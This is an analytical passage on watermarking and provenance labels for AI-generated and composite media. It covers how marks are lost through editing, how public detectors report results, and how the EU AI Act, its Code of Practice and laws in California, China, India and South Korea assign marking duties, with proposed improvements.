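People also doubted a genuine picture of McConnell that his office released later. An expert consulted by PolitiFact concluded that the version on the senator's website was simply cropped from a larger image, perhaps to fit the site's standard picture size. Even if the original had been digitally signed, the cropped copy would therefore no longer have matched it exactly.

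Retouching also makes a watermark weaker evidence that a pictured scene was invented. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 viral news pictures show invented scenes and that 60 of these carry a detectable watermark. If people have retouched 5% of the 900 genuine pictures with tools that add the same mark, 45 genuine pictures carry it too, and 57% of marked pictures show invented scenes. If they have retouched 20%, the figure falls to 25%, although the watermark works as well as before.

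### Who should see an uncertain result?

Young and colleagues advise public tools to show only high-confidence results because they worry that people will trust weaker ones too much, as the Kuwait photograph illustrates. They see the same danger in open watermark detectors as in open AI detectors, and add that attackers could learn to forge a mark. They say a company needs extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before opening a watermark detector.

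Google first tested its detector with journalists and media professionals, then let everyone check images in the Gemini app. On 7 October 2026, it opened the separate SynthID Detector website to the public, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). The site checks images, video and audio for marks from Google and its partners OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had identified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Google's chatbot has also given inconsistent answers about watermarks. The Intercept (2026) asked it three times about a doctored picture that the White House posted, and the last answer contradicted the first. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*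 (Schenk, 2026) describes contradictory answers about the same video file in a single chat. The mark in a file does not change between questions, so these cases count more against delivering results through a chatbot than against publishing them.

The argument for showing uncertain results is that a public tool limited to high-confidence results would hide many useful ones. Screenshots of the McConnell fake could not match a signed manifest, so under Microsoft's scheme their watermark would have given a low-confidence result at best, and such a tool would have shown nothing. Professional fact-checkers with special access could still have used the watermark, but a Reddit user who wanted to check the picture could not have. But the same limit would have kept people from misreading the watermark in the Kuwait photograph.

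Microsoft's advice makes an exception for journalists and civil society groups, who may get weaker signals because they use them as one part of a longer investigation. Young and colleagues also expect people to become more suspicious of media without provenance as signed media becomes common. Public tools might then need to state that they cannot establish a file's origin, so that viewers don't treat missing information as evidence of fakery. This matters most for people who film human rights abuses on phones that don't sign their recordings.

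Alimardani of WITNESS argues for layered trust signals and for teaching people to live with uncertainty instead of asking only whether something is AI. The researchers who tested the joint check want interfaces to show users when a manifest and a watermark conflict. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its articles about fake images but advises against relying on it alone.

Much of the disagreement is about wording. The same watermark reading from the flood photograph could be reported as "This picture is AI-generated," which would be false, or more accurately as "This copy contains a mark from an AI image tool. Somebody has altered the copy since, and the mark does not show which part AI made."

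It is unclear whether people would read the longer version correctly. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's experiments read more into a much shorter label than it stated. Young and colleagues left detailed studies of display to later work and list how to explain mixed authentic and synthetic content as an open research question. Until someone tests such wording, a cautious platform could show the detailed result only to people who ask for it and reserve automatic labels for files that match their manifests.

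## What do the laws require, and can current methods deliver it?

Several governments now require marks or labels on synthetic media. They place most of the duties on the company whose AI system produced the material, although much of the damage to provenance signals happens later, in other people's software. The European Union has the most detailed rules on works that are only partly AI-made.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

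Article 50 gives providers and deployers separate duties. Providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, must mark its audio, image, video and text output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible".

Deployers are people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. When they make a deepfake, they must disclose this in a way people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark isn't enough. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated media that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility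 for it.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, published in the EU's Official Journal, gave providers until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market. The extension didn't cover newer systems or the labelling of deepfakes. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

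The main guide to interpreting the Act is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The European Commission (2026) approved the English text on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, last updated on 5 November, offers 23 languages and describes the guidelines as adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

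### Which edits need a mark?

The Commission's guidelines treat content that mixes AI output with human-made material as synthetic, so a provider isn't exempt from the marking duty just because most of a picture came from a camera. The Act does exempt AI systems that assist with standard editing, and those that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning.

| Edit by an AI system | Does the provider have to mark the result? |
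|---|---|
| Noise reduction, sharpening, minor colour correction | No |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye, blurring faces | No |
| Deleting a background | No |
| Filling in pixels to change a picture's proportions | No |
| Adding, replacing or removing an object so that the meaning changes | Yes |
| Replacing a face, or imitating a specific person's voice | Yes |
| Making a composite that changes how people or events appear | Yes |

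If an AI editor inserts a boat into the flood photograph, the editor's provider has to mark the result. The duty is less clear if the editor erases a lamp-post, because it depends on whether the lamp-post mattered to the picture.

The categories are sensible, but software can't easily apply them. In the Samsung and Toronto paper, AI zoom sharpened a licence plate and also changed its letters. Sharpening is on the exempt list, but changing the letters alters the meaning. A provider that can't tell when sharpening has changed the meaning has good reason to mark every output, and the guidelines don't forbid this. Genuine pictures then get AI marks, as happened to the photograph of the pilot in Kuwait.

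The exemptions also allow some edits that destroy other companies' marks. AI frame extension and AI noise removal both defeated watermarks in the tests described earlier, so a tool that only extends a frame to fit a phone screen or cleans up speech may erase a generator's mark without having to add its own.

### Who is responsible after someone else edits the work?

If a designer at an advertising agency generates the boat and pastes it into the photograph, the agency is the deployer. The Commission wants deployers to judge a work as a whole, including its message and likely audience, so it makes little difference that the boat fills only 15% of the frame. Because the picture falsely shows a rescue, the agency should label it.

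The result changes if the designer takes the boat from a stock-picture site and pastes it in with ordinary software. Under the guidelines, someone who receives AI-generated content but doesn't control the AI system that made it is not a deployer. Whoever generated the boat for the site may have had to label it there, but deployers needn't plan for distribution beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. Article 50 may therefore not require anyone to label the finished photograph.

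Private individuals are exempt too. The Commission's examples of personal use include making deepfakes and sharing them on social media. The generator's provider still has to mark the output, so for these works the machine-readable mark is the only disclosure the Act requires.

Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, but they face no penalty under the AI Act if they don't. The Commission also encourages other professionals who pass on synthetic media to inform their audiences, and notes that other laws may require a broadcaster to label a private person's deepfake.

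The guidelines do not require anyone to restore a mark that a later edit has destroyed. The provider of an AI editing tool is responsible for that tool's output, and the original provider is responsible for how well its marks resist ordinary handling. Providers do not have to keep a full record of a work's history.

Open-source components are another gap. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but the Commission excludes freely released models and other components that do not form a complete system. Someone who builds a private image generator from these components may produce images with no mark.

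The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills these gaps. It requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent marking of deceptive media among the possible measures. The marking measure covers media made with any tool, so it could apply to a composite assembled in an ordinary editing program. But platforms can choose other measures, and smaller ones have no such duty.

### Two layers of marking

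Providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with Article 50. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues led the groups that wrote the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, but companies that don't sign it should expect to explain how their own measures compare.

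Measure 1.1 of the Code requires at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, for images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs no watermark. Companies may add fingerprints or logs but can't rely on them alone. They may replace the two layers with another method if they can prove it performs at least as well.

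A screenshot leaves only the watermark layer, and so does pasting a marked picture into another one with a program that ignores C2PA.

The required metadata also only has to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code encourages companies to name the AI system or the type of edit but doesn't require it, and it recommends combining several operations into a single marker for simplicity. A company could satisfy the Code with metadata that records only "manipulated", without the steps and regions that a C2PA manifest can list.

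### Keeping the marks on other people's work

Measure 1.2, "Non-removal of markings", requires signatories to preserve existing metadata but not other kinds of marks. When somebody feeds marked content into a signatory's AI system, the signatory must keep the metadata as far as is technically feasible and must not intentionally remove or alter it. It may replace the metadata if processing would otherwise make the information inaccurate. The signatory must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, although for open-source systems a note in the documentation is enough.

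The Code has no matching duty for watermarks. Its robustness rules cover only a company's own marks, so a company can comply even if its AI editor destroys another company's watermark during an ordinary edit. This gap is serious for composites, because the watermark may be the only signal left after a picture has lost its manifest, and editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext often erase it.

An editing program can avoid part of this damage by copying the original pixels back outside the selected area. The edit would then be harder to catch with AI detectors, but a mark on the new patch would be better evidence than a detector's result. For edits that redraw the whole scene, a company would need something like SafeMark, but the Commission doesn't expect providers to adopt methods that are still experimental.

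Signatories that run platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata, and the Code doesn't mention the new signed manifest that a recompressed file would need.

### Which tests does the Code require?

Measure 3.3 requires marks to survive typical processing. Its examples include compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, changes of speed or pitch, and recording a screen or loudspeaker. Companies also have to test for deliberate attacks, such as copying a mark or regenerating a work to remove it.

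The lists don't include pasting a marked object into an unmarked picture or inserting a marked clip into a longer recording, but they are open-ended, so an authority could ask for such tests. The Code also requires detection to survive "localised changes", but its example is a user who blurs faces, which leaves most of the mark intact. In the flood photograph, by contrast, 85% of the frame never carried the boat's mark.

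A company could therefore get good results on every test the Code names and still not know whether its mark would be readable in the boat. Google's published tests of SynthID-O don't answer that question either.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-positive rate. Until the EU's AI Office endorses common benchmarks, companies will use their own, so two companies may both report robust marks after tests of very different difficulty.

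### Public detectors

Under Measure 2.1, signatories must provide a free detection tool, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. The tool must be open to the general public if the public may see the content. Companies may restrict two kinds of weak result to verified experts: watermark readings from free-form text, and results from AI detectors that work without marks.

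The Code therefore gives the public watermark readings from recompressed and composite pictures, although Young and colleagues would keep such readings out of public tools. Measure 2.3 requires the tool to explain whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique, which should help careful readers. Companies may also report how much of the work AI made and where the changes are, but they need not. Someone who submits the flood photograph could therefore receive "AI-generated or manipulated, watermark found", which is correct but easily misread.

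Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can support a common way to query several detectors, run a shared detector, or add a signpost that identifies the right one. Sending the picture to every detector would work better for composites, because two signposts in one composite can interfere with each other, but it would also cause more false alarms. If a platform queried 13 detectors and each had an independent false-positive rate of 0.1%, at least one detector would flag about 1.3% of unmarked pictures.

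### Labels that people can see

The Code offers deployers an icon with the letters "AI" and either "generated" or "modified". In user tests, icons with these words were noticeably clearer than icons without them. Deployers should place the icon on the content itself where possible, and the Code encourages them to add an interactive layer describing what changed. The flood photograph would get the "modified" icon, which avoids the mistake Meta made in 2024 with its "Made with AI" label.

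A visible label can outlast metadata. An icon in the top right corner of the flood photograph would survive the crop on the left and the screen recording, although the interactive layer would not. But anyone who wanted to hide the label could crop it out.

Recordings are harder to label because an excerpt can leave out the disclosure. A deepfake video needs a label at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals. The Code also encourages showing a label only during the deepfake segment when the rest is real. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer at the start, and reminders where appropriate. If a producer used a cloned voice for three seconds of the mayor's interview and disclosed it only at the start, sharing just those seconds would be enough to remove the disclosure. Attaching the disclaimer to the cloned segment would prevent this and tell listeners that the rest is genuine.

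### California, China, India and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act, which the legislature amended in 2025, applies to providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer users a visible one. As far as the technology allows, both disclosures have to be permanent or extremely hard to strip out. The same companies also have to offer a free detection tool.

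California goes further than the EU's AI Act with platforms and cameras. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows recognised standards, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it where keeping it is feasible. Makers of cameras and phones first produced for sale from January 2028 must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they capture, and turn this option on by default. The platform rule gives companies a reason to keep C2PA manifests, but it doesn't help when a file has no manifest at upload.

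China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible or audible labels on many kinds of synthetic content and hidden tags in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check the tags and label posts as AI-made if the tag shows it, possibly AI-made if only the user declares it, and suspected AI-made if the platform finds other traces. These grades show viewers the uncertainty, which most Western labels don't do. The main weakness is the reliance on metadata, which programs such as FFmpeg can drop. If a post has no tag or declaration, labelling it depends on the platform's own detection.

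India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amended rules cover realistic audio and pictures created or altered with a computer, so a composite can qualify even if no AI was involved. Routine editing in good faith is exempt. Services that offer tools for making such media must label the output and embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, as far as technically feasible. Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. India's definition fits the flood photograph better than the EU's does, but the checks are limited because AI detectors often miss small pasted edits.

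South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to tell users in advance and to indicate that the output is AI-generated. When the output is hard to tell from reality, users must be able to recognise clearly that it is AI-generated. The Act binds AI businesses, not people who merely use their services, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. If a user cuts an object out of a correctly labelled picture and pastes it into another, the provider's duty does little to inform people who see the composite.

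### Where each duty breaks

| Duty | Who is bound | What defeats it | Who could prevent that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output (EU, California and others) | AI providers | Cutting out a small fragment, or redrawing the picture with AI | Makers of editing software |
| Keep metadata on input (EU Code) | Signatories' AI systems | Any step in a program that doesn't support C2PA | Makers of ordinary editing and conversion software |
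| Label deepfakes (EU) | Professional users of AI | Private use, or reuse of somebody else's AI material | Publishers and platforms |
| Keep provenance data (California, 2027) | Large platforms | Removal before upload, or a screenshot afterwards | Makers of editing and screen-recording software |
| Label posts that carry AI tags (China) | Platforms | Conversion that drops the tag | Makers of conversion software |
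| Record capture (California, 2028) | Makers of cameras and phones | Photographing a screen, or editing without C2PA | Camera makers, through depth checks, and makers of editing software |

Makers of editing software appear repeatedly in the last column, but few of these rules apply to them unless their product is itself an AI system. A program that keeps ingredient manifests, preserves untouched pixels and signs its exports would prevent much of the accidental loss. A legal duty to do all this would be hard to enforce against free programs such as FFmpeg, so it would be more practical to apply it first to the large commercial editors, several of which already support C2PA.

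Phrases such as "technically feasible" make the laws achievable and, in practice, determine how much they require. A company can therefore comply fully even if its mark is gone by the time anyone checks. California's requirement that a mark be "extraordinarily difficult to remove" comes closest to an absolute standard, but no mark in the published tests meets it after a full AI redraw of the picture.

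### Five ways to improve the rules

Signing photos and recordings when they are captured is the best response to generators that add no marks. Lawmakers can't reach every person who runs an open model, but they can regulate the small number of companies that make most phones and cameras. Signed originals also help with composites, because a checker can see what the scene looked like before anything was added. But the evidence against relying on them is just as strong, because photographs of screens can receive valid signatures, attackers have forged capture records on Nikon and Pixel devices, and signing creates real privacy risks for journalists and witnesses. Laws should therefore make signing available and easy to turn off. Courts and platforms shouldn't treat an unsigned recording as suspect, especially while most phones in use can't sign.

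Requiring platforms to preserve marks would affect more files than any other change here. Platforms handle most of the media in circulation, and all eight platforms in *The Washington Post*'s test removed signed metadata. The main objections are that metadata can expose people and that recompression breaks hashes. A platform could address both by signing a new manifest that keeps the edit history and drops names and locations unless the user chooses to share them. This would not restore marks a file had already lost, but it would stop platforms from stripping them from more files.

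Regulators could require tests on composites without passing a new law, because the Code already includes plans for common benchmarks and a task force to work on them. A useful test would shrink and rotate marked objects, then paste them into unmarked pictures so that they cover 5%, 15% and 50% of the frame. It would also put three marked seconds into a three-minute recording, use AI to edit an unrelated part of the work, and combine output from two companies. Companies would report detection, full identification and localisation separately, along with false alarms on unmarked composites. The benchmark by Yao and colleagues suggests that large providers could manage the cost. Developers could tune their marks to the published test, so part of it should stay secret and change every year. Of the five proposals, this one offers the most benefit for its cost.

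Labelling by region would tell people which part of a composite is artificial, which is what they most want to know. C2PA can record regions, and the Code permits detectors to show them. However, localisation software sometimes outlines the wrong object, and an outline looks precise even when it is wrong. Platforms could start by showing regions recorded in valid manifests and leave estimated regions to investigators. Labelling by degree is a much weaker idea because a percentage would make the most deceptive edits look trivial. The boat is 15% of its picture, and the mayor's false order is under 2% of her interview.

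Some would judge media by harm and deception instead of origin, because origin alone does not show whether something misleads. A skilled person can fake a rescue without AI, AI can sharpen a genuine photograph without misleading anyone, and an unaltered picture with a false caption can do as much damage as a deepfake. But a machine can sometimes verify origin, whereas deception depends on context, audience and intent. Asking platforms to rule on deception automatically for millions of posts would make them judges of truth, and would probably suppress satire and unusual but genuine news.

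The EU's rules reasonably base a provider's duty to add a hidden mark on the content's origin, and a deployer's duty to add a visible label on the risk of deceiving people. The deception test should also apply to professionals who knowingly publish a deceptive composite made from someone else's AI material, since they know what they changed and the test wouldn't depend on a detector.
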